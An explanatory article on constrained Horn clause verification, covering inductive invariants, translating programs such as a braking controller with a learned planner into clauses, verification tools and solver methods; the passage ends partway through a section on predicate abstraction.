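# Horn-Clause Verification of Machine-Learning and Autonomous Software

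## What is a safety proof, and what is a constrained Horn clause?

Horn-clause verification is a family of techniques for automatically proving that a program never does something it must not do. A translator turns the program and the requirement into a set of logical implications called constrained Horn clauses (CHCs). A second program, the CHC solver, looks for either a proof that the requirement always holds or a run that violates it. *Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification and Synthesis* (Gurfinkel, 2026) lists uses that range from checking loops to type inference and the verification of distributed systems. The method was first developed for ordinary software. Programs that drive a car or control a machine are harder to verify because many contain neural networks and because the harm to be avoided happens outside the computer.

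### States, runs and safety properties

The *state* of a program consists of the values of its variables and the place it has reached in its code, which together determine what it can do next. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and moves from each state to the next by one step of the program. A program can have many runs, because inputs differ or because several processes take turns in an order that nobody controls. An *assertion* is a condition that a programmer attaches to a point in the code. A run fails if it reaches that point when the condition is false.

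A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished it from a *liveness property*, which requires that something does happen, for instance that the program finishes. In his first example, two processes share a buffer of limited size. The sender must never put a message into a full buffer, and the receiver must never take a message from an empty one. The safety properties that matter here all require that no run reaches any state in a given set of bad states. A system can satisfy such a property without doing anything useful, as when a car avoids hitting anyone because it never leaves the garage.

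A test executes one run of a program, so a test suite checks only a sample of the possible runs. Lamport observed that programs with several processes have too many possible execution orders to test exhaustively. Two processes that take twenty steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways on the same inputs, and a loop with no fixed limit adds runs of every length. A safety proof covers all of these runs, but only as the logic describes them, whereas a test exercises the real code on a real machine.

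### Inductive invariants

Induction is what lets a finite argument cover infinitely many runs. Take a counter that starts at 0, rises by 2 for ever and must never equal 7, with x an integer of unlimited size:

```
x := 0
repeat forever:
    assert x ≠ 7
    x := x + 2
```

Nobody can check this program by watching it, since it never stops. But 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd. The condition "x is even" is an *inductive invariant* that proves the program safe, and it does so by meeting three conditions:

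1. It is true at the start.
2. Each step preserves it: if it is true before the step, it is true afterwards.
3. It excludes the bad states.

*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) calls these three requirements initiation, consecution and sufficiency. Strictly, a condition that meets the first two is an inductive invariant, and the third makes it strong enough to prove safety. Other candidates for the counter show how meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet.

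| Candidate | True at 0 | Preserved by adding 2 | Excludes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no |
| x ≠ 7 | yes | no, since 5 leads to 7 | yes |
| x is even | yes | yes | yes |
| x ≥ 0 and x is not 1, 3, 5 or 7 | yes | yes | yes |

The condition in the second row, "x ≠ 7", is the property to be proved. It is true in every run, but it is not an inductive invariant. The counter never reaches 5, but the condition allows 5, and the next step from 5 gives 7. The proof therefore has to establish a condition stronger than "x ≠ 7".

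Rümmer's example is a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, keeping two neighbouring ones in variables a and b. The proof must show that a is not negative when the loop ends. The condition a ≥ 0 holds in every run, but it can't be proved by induction on its own, because it doesn't rule out a = 0, b = −1, and the next step from there would make a negative by setting it to the old b. Adding the condition b ≥ 0 makes the proof work. Finding such a strengthening is the hard part of most safety proofs, for the same reason that finding the right induction hypothesis can be hard in mathematics.

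An invariant can be an *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes every state the program can reach and possibly some it can't. For example, "x is even" allows −4, a value the counter never reaches. The invariant still proves the program safe as long as it includes no bad states.

### The clauses

The three conditions translate directly into logic. Rybalchenko (2014), in *(Quantified) Horn Constraint Solving for Program Verification and Synthesis*, gives the general pattern: one formula for the starting states, one for the steps, one for the safe states, and an unknown *inv* that has to fit all three. For the counter, with x′ as the value of x after a step, the pattern becomes:

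```
(1)  x = 0                  →  Inv(x)
(2)  Inv(x) ∧ x′ = x + 2    →  Inv(x′)
(3)  Inv(x) ∧ x = 7         →  false
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Inv is an *unknown relation*, which the clauses constrain but don't define. "x is even" is one meaning that makes all three clauses true.

A constrained Horn clause in general has the form

```
for all values of the variables:   C ∧ B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ  →  H
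```

C is the *constraint*, a formula in a known theory such as integer arithmetic, with no unknown relations. Each B is an unknown relation applied to terms, and there may be any number of them, including none. H, the *head*, is either one unknown relation applied to terms or "false". Everything to the left of the arrow is the *body*. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (Weiser, Esen and Rümmer, 2026) uses the customary names for the three kinds of clause. In the counter example, clause (1) is a *fact* because its body has no unknown relation, clause (2) is a *rule*, and clause (3) is a *goal* because its head is "false".

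A clause is *linear* if its body contains at most one unknown relation, whether or not its arithmetic is linear. All three clauses above are linear. Recursive functions produce non-linear clauses. For example, a function that calls itself twice and adds the results needs a clause that depends on the results of both calls. Unknown relations can also represent things other than loop invariants. In Rümmer's treatment of a recursive Fibonacci function, one relation represents the precondition, which constrains the function's input, and another represents the postcondition, which constrains its result.

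A clause is "Horn" because it has a single conclusion. It cannot end in "A or B", which would leave a choice open. Clause (1) requires Inv to contain 0. Clause (2) then requires it to contain 2, 4, 6 and so on, and no clause requires any other value. The facts and rules therefore have a smallest solution, which here is exactly the set of values the counter takes. *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2021) explains that facts and rules always have a smallest solution, and that the whole set of clauses has a solution if and only if this smallest one also satisfies the goals.

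### Satisfiable means safe

A set of clauses is *satisfiable* ("sat") if some meaning of the unknown relations, called a solution, makes every clause true, and *unsatisfiable* ("unsat") if none does. Under the encoding used here, the clauses are satisfiable exactly when the program is safe. Any solution must contain every state the program can reach, because the facts require it to include the starting states and the rules require it to include every state that follows from one already in it. The goals exclude bad states from the solution, so the program can't reach one. Conversely, if no run reaches a bad state, the set of reachable states is itself a solution.

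The evidence for "satisfiable" is a *model*, which gives a formula for each unknown relation, such as "x is even" for Inv. The evidence for "unsatisfiable" is a *derivation*, which *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (2026) defines as a finite tree of rule applications with facts at its leaves and "false" at its root. For example, if the counter must avoid 6 instead of 7, clause (1) gives Inv(0), three uses of clause (2) give Inv(2), Inv(4) and Inv(6), and the altered goal gives "false". These five applications, in order, are the failing run. With linear clauses the tree is a chain, as it is here, but it branches where a non-linear clause has several unknown relations to establish.

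A slightly richer program from Weiser and colleagues shows both kinds of evidence. It picks an arbitrary starting value for x, saves it as x₀, and then alternately adds 2 and subtracts 1. It can stop at any point. If the requirement is that x ends equal to x₀, the program is unsafe. One pass through the loop gives x₀ + 2, so a single derivation of three clause applications describes a failure for every starting value. The program does satisfy the weaker requirement x ≥ x₀, but that condition is not inductive, because subtracting 1 when x = x₀ would violate it. A model must also account for which operation comes next: x is at least x₀ before an addition and at least x₀ + 1 before a subtraction.

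Clauses may have a solution that the constraint language cannot express. For example, a program that builds up the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 by repeated addition may need the invariant y = x², which linear arithmetic cannot express. The clauses are then satisfiable, but a solver whose models are limited to linear arithmetic cannot produce a model to show it.

The terminology is also confusing. In *Program Verification as Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2012), Bjørner, McMillan and Rybalchenko noted that the query commands of Z3, a widely used solver, follow the opposite convention: a query is "satisfiable" when a derivation reaches it, so if the query describes the bad states, "satisfiable" means the program is unsafe. Anyone reading a tool's output has to know which convention it uses.

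### What the solver has to invent

Most CHC solvers are built on an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers, arrays or bits can be made true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are the rules of arithmetic, arrays and so on. Given the formula "x > 3 and y > 2 and x + y = 5" over the integers, the solver reports that no values work. If y > 2 is changed to y < 2, it can return x = 4 and y = 1.

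This is enough to check a proposed invariant. For "x is even", the SMT solver checks whether x can be 0 and odd, whether x can be even while x + 2 is odd, and whether x can be even and equal to 7. None of these is possible, so no values violate the clauses and the proof is complete. For "x ≠ 7", the second check becomes whether x can differ from 7 while x + 2 equals 7. The solver returns x = 5, which violates the second clause.

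But someone had to propose "x is even". Bjørner and colleagues note that a tool can check each condition separately if a person supplies the invariant, but must otherwise find one meaning for the unknown relation that satisfies all the conditions together. A CHC solver adds this search. The problem is much harder than checking and is undecidable in general, so De Angelis and colleagues allow such a solver a third answer, "unknown".

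### Where the format came from

The clauses are named after the logician Alfred Horn. In *On sentences which are true of direct unions of algebras* (1951), Horn studied a question that Alfred Tarski had suggested in a 1947 seminar, about which statements stay true when one combines algebraic structures in which they are true. Two decades later Robert Kowalski and Alain Colmerauer found that clauses written in a certain style could run as programs, and their collaboration led to the language Prolog. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the Marseille group that built Prolog did not know at the time that it was using Horn clauses. Jaffar and Lassez introduced a scheme for adding constraints in *Constraint Logic Programming* (1987), and Prolog Heritage's *1989* names Prolog III, CLP(R) and CHIP as its first implementations. De Angelis and colleagues point out that constrained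 Horn clauses are the same thing as constraint logic programs; verification researchers prefer the newer name for clauses that they want to solve rather than run. In the 2010s the clauses became a common format. Bjørner and colleagues proposed them as an exchange language, so that one group could deal with the meaning of a programming language while another built solvers, and Gurfinkel still counts that separation as a key advantage.

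### Learned components and closed loops

Software that drives a vehicle usually combines ordinary code with learned components. Programmers write the *ordinary code*, which typically reads the sensors, switches between operating modes, enforces limits on steering and braking commands, and starts a fallback routine when a message fails to arrive. A *learned component* gets its behaviour from training and is usually a neural network. A network performs a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so in principle it can also be written as constraints. But its numbers come from training rather than from a programmer, and often nobody can write a formula for its correct output, such as an assertion that an image contains a pedestrian.

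The line between AI and ordinary code is not always obvious. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a generative network that produces trajectories for its cars and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo (2026) calls the verification layer "AI-based" as well. Other companies may use even less ordinary code. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warns of the risks in competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" AI systems, though he is not a neutral source.

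The bad states of a vehicle, such as a collision, also lie outside its software. The controller and its physical surroundings form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the other over time. A braking command changes the car's speed, and the new speed changes the next sensor reading. Waymo trains and tests its driving software in closed-loop simulation, where each simulated drive is again one run out of very many. A proof that no run ends in a collision needs a state that includes the car's real position and speed, and clause (2) must describe how they change as well as what the code does. That description of the road and the brakes is an assumption, and the solver does not check whether it is correct.

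## How is a program translated into Horn clauses?

The counter had one variable and no inputs. The braking program below has two variables and a learned planner that proposes speeds. It moves a vehicle towards an obstacle 100 units away, and all its quantities are integers:

```
d := 100                         distance to the obstacle
v := 0                           speed, in units per pass
repeat forever:
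    d := d − v                   the vehicle moves
    assert d ≥ 0                 it has not passed the obstacle
    u := planner()               the planner proposes a speed
    if u < 0 or u > d: u := 0    the guard
    v := u
```

The planner could be a neural network that takes camera images and outputs a speed. The line after it is a *guard*, ordinary code that replaces the proposed speed with 0 if it is negative or larger than the remaining distance. The physics is crude, since the speed can drop from 100 to 0 in one pass, but a reader can check every step by hand.

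### The three clauses

At the top of the loop, the values of d and v determine everything that can happen next, apart from what the planner proposes. One unknown relation, Inv(d, v), is therefore enough:

```
(1)  d = 100 ∧ v = 0   →  Inv(d, v)

(2)  Inv(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v ∧
     ( (0 ≤ u ≤ d′ ∧ v′ = u) ∨ (¬(0 ≤ u ≤ d′) ∧ v′ = 0) )   →  Inv(d′, v′)

(3)  Inv(d, v) ∧ d − v ≤ −1   →  false
```

The sign ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Clause (2) describes one full pass through the loop, and the two sides of its "or" correspond to the two outcomes of the guard. Clause (3) describes a failed assertion. The program checks the distance just after the move, so the clause tests d − v rather than d.

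The obvious candidate for Inv is the assertion itself, d ≥ 0. It is true in every run but not inductive. It allows the state d = 1, v = 5, and the next move from there gives d = −4. The program never reaches that state, but d ≥ 0 doesn't exclude it, because it doesn't relate the speed to the distance. The condition 0 ≤ v ≤ d does:

- Clause (1) holds because 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100.
- Clause (2) holds because v ≤ d makes the new distance d − v at least 0. The guard then sets the new speed either to a u between 0 and the new distance, or to 0.
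- Clause (3) holds because v ≤ d rules out d − v ≤ −1.

Other solutions include v ≤ d, which drops the lower bound, and 0 ≤ v ≤ d ≤ 100, which describes exactly the 5,151 states the program can reach. Leaving out the 100 lets the same proof work for any nonnegative starting distance. The next section covers how a solver finds such a condition.

### Why the proof covers every planner

Clause (2) must hold for all values of its variables, and it doesn't restrict u beyond describing how the guard handles it. It therefore covers every integer the planner could return. The proof holds for every planner, whether well trained, badly trained or random, and it still holds if the planner is retrained. The planner may also return different values on two passes that start from the same d and v.

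The proof assumes that the planner cannot change d or v. It also does not show that the planner ever returns. If it doesn't, the program hangs before reaching another assertion, so the run counts as safe under the clauses, although a real vehicle would keep rolling at its last speed.

A small change in the encoding would invalidate the result. *Software Model Checking with Horn Clauses* (Bjørner, 2014) gives the example of a program that goes to an error if unknown(x) > 0, where the function "unknown" is unspecified. If the clauses leave that function for the solver to interpret, the solver can choose one that always returns 0 and report the program as safe. The same would happen here if the translator deleted the guard and wrote the planner as a function symbol for the solver to interpret. The solver could choose a planner that always returns 0, which keeps the vehicle still, and return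 "satisfiable", which would mean only that *some* planner is safe. With u as an ordinary variable, the program without a guard is correctly reported as unsafe, because the planner can propose 101 and the next move then takes d from 100 to −1.

### A faulty guard

Suppose a programmer makes the guard compare u with the distance *before* the move, perhaps by reading a stored value that is one pass out of date. In clause (2), the condition 0 ≤ u ≤ d′ becomes 0 ≤ u ≤ d in both places. The clauses are now unsatisfiable, and a short derivation shows why:

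```
Inv(100, 0)      the start
Inv(100, 100)    the vehicle stands still; the planner proposes 100, and 100 ≤ 100
Inv(0, 100)      it moves 100 units; the planner proposes 100, and the old distance was 100
false            the next move gives d = −100
```

On the second pass the vehicle has already reached the obstacle, but the guard still compares the proposal with 100. The failure also occurs with a lower first speed. If the planner proposes 1 and then 100, the distances are 100, 99 and −1. A test with a sensible planner could easily miss this bug, because a planner that slows down near the obstacle never triggers it.

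### The connection with Hoare logic

The method builds on the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. A *Hoare triple* {P} S {Q} states that if condition P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. To prove a triple about a loop, someone has to supply an invariant. De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues (2016), in *Horn Clause Transformation for Program Verification*, show how clauses turn that invariant into an unknown. Their program sets x and y to 0 and, while x < n, adds 1 to x and 2 to y. The triple to prove is that if n ≥ 1 at the start, then y > x at the end:

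```
x = 0 ∧ y = 0 ∧ n ≥ 1         →  P(x, y, n)
P(x, y, n) ∧ x < n            →  P(x + 1, y + 2, n)
P(x, y, n) ∧ x ≥ n ∧ y ≤ x    →  false
```

One solution is "y = 2x and n ≥ 1". When the loop ends, x is at least n and therefore at least 1, so y = 2x is greater than x. This program checks its requirement only on leaving the loop, unlike the braking program, so the goal contains the exit condition x ≥ n.

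Clauses can also be computed from the program text using the *weakest precondition*, as in Bjørner's slides. This is the least demanding condition that must hold before a statement to guarantee that a condition Q holds after it.

| Statement | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| x := E | Q, with E in place of x |
| x := any value | Q for every value of x |
| assert A | A and Q |
| assume A | Q, if A holds |
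| S₁ followed by S₂ | whatever S₁ needs in order to establish what S₂ needs |

For the braking program, Q is Inv(d, v), which must hold again when the loop returns to its top. The calculation runs backwards from the last line:

1. Before v := u, the condition is Inv(d, u).
2. Before the guard, it is Inv(d, u) if 0 ≤ u ≤ d, and Inv(d, 0) otherwise.
3. Before the planner call, the same must hold for every u, because the call can set u to any value.
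4. Before the assertion, d ≥ 0 must hold as well.
5. Before the move, d − v takes the place of d throughout.

Inv(d, v) must imply the final condition. The part from the assertion, d − v ≥ 0, gives clause (3). The rest gives clause (2), where d′ stands for d − v.

### One relation for each program point

A larger program has many loops and branches, and a translator needs a recipe that works for all of them. In *The Relationship between Craig Interpolation and Recursion-Free Horn Clauses* (2013), each point in the program's control-flow graph gets its own unknown relation. Each edge between two points becomes a clause, and the assertion becomes a clause that ends in "false". Applied to the braking program, the recipe gives:

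```
d = 100 ∧ v = 0                →  Head(d, v)
Head(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v        →  Moved(d′)
Moved(d) ∧ d ≤ −1              →  false
Moved(d) ∧ d ≥ 0               →  Planned(d, u)
Planned(d, u) ∧ 0 ≤ u ≤ d      →  Head(d, u)
Planned(d, u) ∧ ¬(0 ≤ u ≤ d)   →  Head(d, 0)
```

The relations include only the variables that the program will still use. Moved has no v because the program overwrites the old speed before reading it again. In the fourth clause, u appears only in the conclusion, so it can be any integer.

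These clauses also show where d ≥ 0 is too weak. It works as the meaning of Moved and Planned, since the assertion sits between those two points. The proof needs the stronger condition 0 ≤ v ≤ d only at the head of the loop, where the vehicle is about to move. A translator can keep all the points or merge everything between two visits to the loop head into one clause, as clause (2) does. SeaHorn, a verifier for C programs, offers both. Its developers found that the merged form is often faster to solve, while the detailed form is more useful for reading the proof or the failing run.

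The translator can also write clauses for a *backward* invariant, which contains every state from which a failure can follow. Rybalchenko shows that the same solver can work with these clauses. For the braking program, they would start from the states with d − v ≤ −1, add every state that leads to one of them, and require that the resulting set exclude d = 100, v = 0. The solution is v > d. No state with v ≤ d leads into that set, because the guard keeps the speed from exceeding the distance while the distance is at least zero.

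### Function calls and recursion

If the guard is a separate function, the translator can give it a *summary*: a relation between its inputs and its result.

```
0 ≤ u ≤ d                                    →  Clamp(u, d, u)
¬(0 ≤ u ≤ d)                                 →  Clamp(u, d, 0)
Inv(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v ∧ Clamp(u, d′, v′)    →  Inv(d′, v′)
```

The last clause is non-linear because it has two unknown relations in its body, one for the caller's state at the call and one for what the function did. The solver has to find a meaning for both. For Clamp, "if d ≥ 0, the result lies between 0 and d" is enough. A programmer might write this condition as a contract for the guard, but here the solver would find it as part of the proof.

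A translator could avoid the extra relation by copying the function's body into every place that calls it. Copying can make the program exponentially larger, however, and it never ends for a function that calls itself. Matsushita, Tsukada and Kobayashi (2020), in *RustHorn*, use a well-known puzzle as their example, McCarthy's 91 function. It returns n − 10 if n is greater than 100, and otherwise calls itself on n + 11 and then calls itself again on the result. The claim is that it returns 91 for every n up to 101:

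```
n > 100 ∧ r = n − 10                      →  Mc(n, r)
n ≤ 100 ∧ Mc(n + 11, s) ∧ Mc(s, r)        →  Mc(n, r)
n ≤ 101 ∧ Mc(n, r) ∧ r ≠ 91               →  false
```

The two calls give two unknown relations in the second clause. A solution is "r = 91, or else n > 100 and r = n − 10". A solver can verify this solution without following the recursion, which for small n goes through many nested calls. Like a Hoare triple, the proof applies only to calls that finish.

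A function's summary describes only calls that return, so it misses a failed assertion inside the function, which stops the program. SeaHorn therefore adds two true-or-false arguments to the summary, one for whether an error had occurred before the call and one for whether an error has occurred by its end. Each caller passes the second value to its own caller until it reaches the main function.

The solver infers only the facts about a function that it needs to prove some assertion. *An encoding of array verification problems into array-free Horn clauses* (2015) points out that clauses without a goal have a trivial solution, in which every relation is "true". An answer of "satisfiable" for a program with no assertions therefore proves nothing about the program.

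### Memory as an array

In the braking program, a variable changes only where the code assigns to it by name. A C program can also access a memory cell through a *pointer*, which holds the cell's address, and two pointers can hold the same address. The standard translation represents the whole memory as one array and each pointer as a position in it. Every relation for a function then takes the array before the call and the array after it as arguments.

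Matsushita and colleagues show how this can produce a false alarm. Their function takes a pointer and may return "true" at once. Otherwise, it saves the value at that address, creates a new variable, calls itself with a pointer to that variable, and returns whether the value at the original address is still the same. It always is, because the inner calls access only new variables. But SeaHorn's clauses at best make the new variable's address different from the one in the current call, so the address passed two calls further down can be the same as the original one. The clauses then allow an inner call to overwrite the original value, and SeaHorn reports a failure that cannot happen.

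Adding a counter for the highest address in use removes the false alarm but makes the proof harder. The invariant must then state that *every* cell up to that address is unchanged, and most solvers that support arrays fail on universally quantified invariants like this one. Verifiers therefore first run a pointer analysis, which tries to show that certain pointers can never share an address, so that the translator can use several small arrays instead of one. Matsushita and colleagues think such analyses have quite limited reach.

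RustHorn, a prototype verifier, translates Rust programs, for which the compiler already enforces rules about sharing. At any moment, either one reference may change a memory cell and no other may use it, or several may read it and none may change it. When a function *borrows* a variable, it gets temporary permission to change it, and the owner cannot use the variable until the borrow ends. RustHorn therefore doesn't need an array to model memory. It represents a borrowed reference as a pair of values, the current one and the one at the end of the borrow.

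For example, a function takes references to a and b and returns the reference to the larger one. The caller adds 1 through that reference and then claims that a and b differ. With a° and b° for the final values, the clauses are, slightly shortened:

```
a ≥ b ∧ b° = b   →  TakeMax((a, a°), (b, b°), (a, a°))
a < b ∧ a° = a   →  TakeMax((a, a°), (b, b°), (b, b°))
TakeMax((a, a°), (b, b°), (c, c°)) ∧ c° = c + 1 ∧ a° = b°   →  false
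```

If a is 5 and b is 3, the pairs are (5, 6) and (3, 3). The 6 is not available to the function when it runs, but a clause can mention a value that a later step will set. Translated this way, the function that caused the false alarm has a solution with no arrays, in which its result is always "true".

### Arrays and lists as data

Some programs have requirements about a whole collection, so they need statements about the whole collection. For example, if all the elements of an array from position i to position n − 1 are positive integers, then their sum is at least n − i. In their 2021 survey, De Angelis and colleagues translate this claim into one relation that checks the elements and another that adds them up. Solving the clauses directly would need an invariant about every element, so they merge the two relations into one that covers the array in a single pass and holds only for a counterexample.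 At the end of the array, a counterexample would need a sum of 0 to be less than 0, so the merged relation has no starting fact. A relation that is never true therefore satisfies the clauses, which proves the claim.

Lists and trees, which programming languages often define as *algebraic data types*, raise the same difficulty. A list is either empty or a first element followed by another list, so a function on lists is usually recursive and becomes a set of recursive clauses. *Contract Strengthening through Constrained Horn Clause Verification* (De Angelis, Pettorossi and colleagues, 2022) presents a Scala program that reverses a list by reversing everything after the first element and then appending that element. Its contract states that a list in ascending order comes out in descending order. Two leading CHC solvers, Eldarica and Spacer, could not solve the clauses, and neither could Stainless,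 a verifier for Scala, within 100 seconds.

The contract was true but, like d ≥ 0, too weak to prove by itself. Appending x keeps the reversed list in descending order only if x is no larger than any element already in it, and the contract doesn't guarantee that. The researchers ran a tool that rewrites the clauses to contain only integers and true-or-false values. Spacer then found a solution, which they translated back into a stronger contract: any number no larger than the first element of the ascending list is also no larger than every element of the reversed one. With that addition, Stainless proved the program correct. The example is small, and no tool existed to translate Scala into clauses, so the experiment is evidence about the rewriting step rather than about a complete verifier.

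### Several processes at once

In a real vehicle the planner would probably run as a separate process and write its latest proposal into a shared variable whenever it is ready. The guard and the line v := u are then two steps, and the planner can act between them:

```
Planned(d, u) ∧ 0 ≤ u ≤ d   →  Accepted(d, u)    the guard accepts u
Accepted(d, u)              →  Accepted(d, w)    the planner overwrites u with any w
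Accepted(d, u)              →  Head(d, u)        v := u
```

The program is now unsafe even though its guard is correct. At distance 100, the planner writes 50 to u and the guard accepts it. The planner then writes 101, which the program copies into v. If the control process first copies u into a private variable, then checks and uses only that copy, the original proof works again.

This encoding covers every interleaving of the two processes. It has one relation for each combination of positions and one clause for each step that either process can take. This reduces Lamport's problem of too many execution orders, because two processes of twenty steps each have only 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of positions. Each additional process still multiplies that number.

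*Rely-guarantee* reasoning avoids the multiplication by treating each process separately, together with a description of what the others may do to it. The survey by De Angelis and colleagues lists it among the proof rules that researchers have turned into patterns of clauses. For a process A that runs beside a process B, with s for the state, the pattern is:

```
Start(s)                    →  ReachA(s)
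ReachA(s) ∧ StepA(s, s′)    →  ReachA(s′)
ReachA(s) ∧ StepA(s, s′)    →  ByA(s, s′)
ReachA(s) ∧ ByB(s, s′)      →  ReachA(s′)
```

Start and StepA are constraints taken from the program. A guarantees that its own changes stay within ByA, and relies on B's changes staying within ByB. The encoding also includes the same four clauses with A and B exchanged, and a goal that excludes every bad state contained in both ReachA and ReachB. In the repaired braking program, the control process needs to rely only on the planner not changing d, v and the private copy. However, if each process's relations leave out the other's private variables and position, the clauses can be unsatisfiable even though the program is safe, so a derivation no longer always describes a real failure.

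### Translators for real languages

C, Java and Rust have far more features than these examples, so most translators first use an existing compiler to reduce the program to a simpler intermediate language, then translate that into Horn clauses.

| Tool | Language | Starting point | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaHorn | C | LLVM bitcode, after optimisation | no formal proof that the translation is correct |
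| Hornix | C | LLVM intermediate representation | integer programs only |
| JayHorn | Java | Java bytecode | no formal proof that the translation is correct |
| RustHorn | Rust | a simplified core of the language | no unsafe code, traits or closures |
| SolCMC | Solidity | the language's own compiler | has to treat other parties' code as arbitrary |
| WebAssembly encoding (2026) | WebAssembly | the language itself | a subset; preliminary experiments |

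Many languages share LLVM's compiler components, so a translator that starts from LLVM's intermediate form can in principle serve all of them. SeaHorn lets the user choose how much of the memory to include: only numbers, numbers and addresses, or the contents of memory as well. Hornix is much newer, and Blicha, Kofroň and Glitta (2026), in *Hornix*, describe it as being at an early stage, with a choice of three solvers. In their survey, De Angelis and colleagues report the JayHorn developers' argument that most steps of the translation are easy to test because they only rewrite bytecode. Testing is weaker than the proof that Matsushita and colleagues give for RustHorn, but their proof covers only a simplified core of Rust. The RustHorn prototype doesn't handle "unsafe" blocks, which programmers use to switch off some of the compiler's checks, typically for low-level work such as accessing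 hardware.

SolCMC is part of the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. These programs often call other people's code, which SolCMC treats as something that might do anything, much as the braking program treats its planner. The University of Lugano's page *Horn Clauses* lists SolCMC among the projects connected with the university's solver, Golem.

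WebAssembly is a low-level language that web browsers can run. Akihisa Yagi, Ken Sakayori and Naoki Kobayashi translate it into Horn clauses in work included in HCVS's *Horn Clauses for Verification and Synthesis*, the programme of a July 2026 workshop. One obstacle was the indirect call, where the program uses a table to look up which function to call next. A simple encoding has to consider every function in the table, so they keep only those whose type fits the call. Another obstacle was the large block of code that runs after an error, which they replace with a summary.

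VeriMAP, a tool for C by De Angelis and colleagues, instead uses an interpreter for C written as a set of Horn clauses. It combines the interpreter with the program and simplifies the result until no trace of the interpreter remains. This process produced the three clauses for the loop with x and y. This way, people need to check the interpreter and the simplifier only once, rather than a separate translation rule for every feature.

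### Control and flight software

Control engineers often write in Lustre or draw block diagrams in Simulink instead of programming in C. A Lustre program repeatedly computes its outputs and next state from its inputs and current state, so it already has the form of clauses (1) and (2). Zustre translates Lustre into Horn clauses, and CoCoSim, which NASA helped develop, translates Simulink diagrams into Lustre.

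SeaHorn's developers used it to check that two open-source autopilots for small aircraft, both written in C, never read or write outside the bounds of an array. SeaHorn proved this for both mnav, which has 160,000 lines, and Paparazzi, which has 20,000. A NASA analyser used for comparison proved it only for Paparazzi and left warnings on 4% of the checks in mnav. The clauses for mnav had to include the contents of memory, while those for Paparazzi needed only numbers and addresses. The translation can therefore handle real control code of this size. But any C program should stay within its array bounds, and the clauses contained nothing about the aircraft's position or speed, so the proofs don't rule out a crash.

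## How does a solver prove safety or find a failing run?

Once a program is translated into clauses, the solver has to find either a meaning for every unknown relation, such as 0 ≤ v ≤ d for Inv, or a derivation of "false". Researchers have developed several very different search methods, and each fails on some programs that another handles easily.

### Why every solver sometimes gives up

No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every set of clauses over linear integer arithmetic. Gurfinkel (2019), in *Constrained Horn Clauses (CHC)*, notes that there are many easy proofs of this, for example by reduction from counter machines. A *counter machine* is a minimal computer with a numbered list of instructions and a few counters that hold nonnegative integers. It can add 1 to a counter, or check whether a counter is 0 and subtract 1 if it isn't. With one unknown relation per instruction, the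 translation is direct. Some of the clauses for a machine with two counters might be:

```
a = 0 ∧ b = 0       →  P₁(a, b)         start at instruction 1
P₁(a, b)            →  P₂(a + 1, b)     instruction 1: add 1 to a
P₂(a, b) ∧ b = 0    →  P₄(a, b)         instruction 2: if b is 0, go to 4
P₂(a, b) ∧ b ≥ 1    →  P₃(a, b − 1)     otherwise subtract 1 and go to 3
P₉(a, b)            →  false            instruction 9: halt
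```

The complete set is unsatisfiable exactly when the machine halts. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a solver that always answered correctly could determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

*Bounded model checking* finds a failing run of an unsafe program by checking all runs of one step, then all runs of two steps, and so on. Bjørner points out that no comparable search exists for "satisfiable" in general. A solver could test every formula of linear arithmetic as an invariant, and it would succeed whenever a suitable formula exists. But if every safe program had such a formula, running the two searches side by side would settle every problem, which is impossible. Some safe programs must therefore have no invariant that linear arithmetic can express. The earlier program that builds up squares is one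 example.

Every solver for these clauses therefore sometimes runs out of time or returns "unknown". Restricted problems can be decidable, such as those where every variable is true or false. For these, Gurfinkel gives a running time proportional to the size of the state graph for linear clauses, and a cubic running time for non-linear clauses. The braking program is also easy in principle because a solver could list its 5,151 reachable states, but listing no longer works if the starting distance can be any nonnegative integer.

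### Predicate abstraction and interpolation

A simple way to look for an invariant is to choose from a fixed list of conditions. The Houdini algorithm, which Bjørner describes, assumes that all of them hold and removes any that a clause violates. Suppose the list for the braking program is d = 100, v = 0, d ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and v ≤ d. All five hold at the start. The planner can propose a positive speed, so Houdini removes v = 0. The vehicle can then move, so Houdini also removes d = 100. The other three pass every further check, and v ≤ d rules out a failed assertion. Houdini always stops, since it can only remove conditions, but it can't find v ≤ d unless that condition is on the list.

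Eldarica can add missing conditions. It uses *predicate abstraction*, which groups states according to which conditions, or predicates, they satisfy. Somorjai, Dobos-Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Bottoms Up for CHCs*, describe the loop that refines such an abstraction:

1. Work out which groups the program can reach, assuming that a group can do anything that any of its members can do.
2. If no reachable group contains a bad state, the program is safe.
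3. Otherwise, replay the path to the bad state with the exact constraints. If the replay works, it is a failing run.
4. If the replay fails, make the abstraction finer so that it excludes this path, discard the groups that the path wrongly reached, and continue.

Suppose the only predicate for the braking program is d ≥ 0. The group of states that satisfy it contains both the start (d = 100, v = 0) and the state d = 1, v = 5, from which the next assertion fails. The abstract path therefore goes straight from the start to a failure. Replaying the path shows that the program cannot follow it, because the starting values contradict the failure condition d − v ≤ −1.

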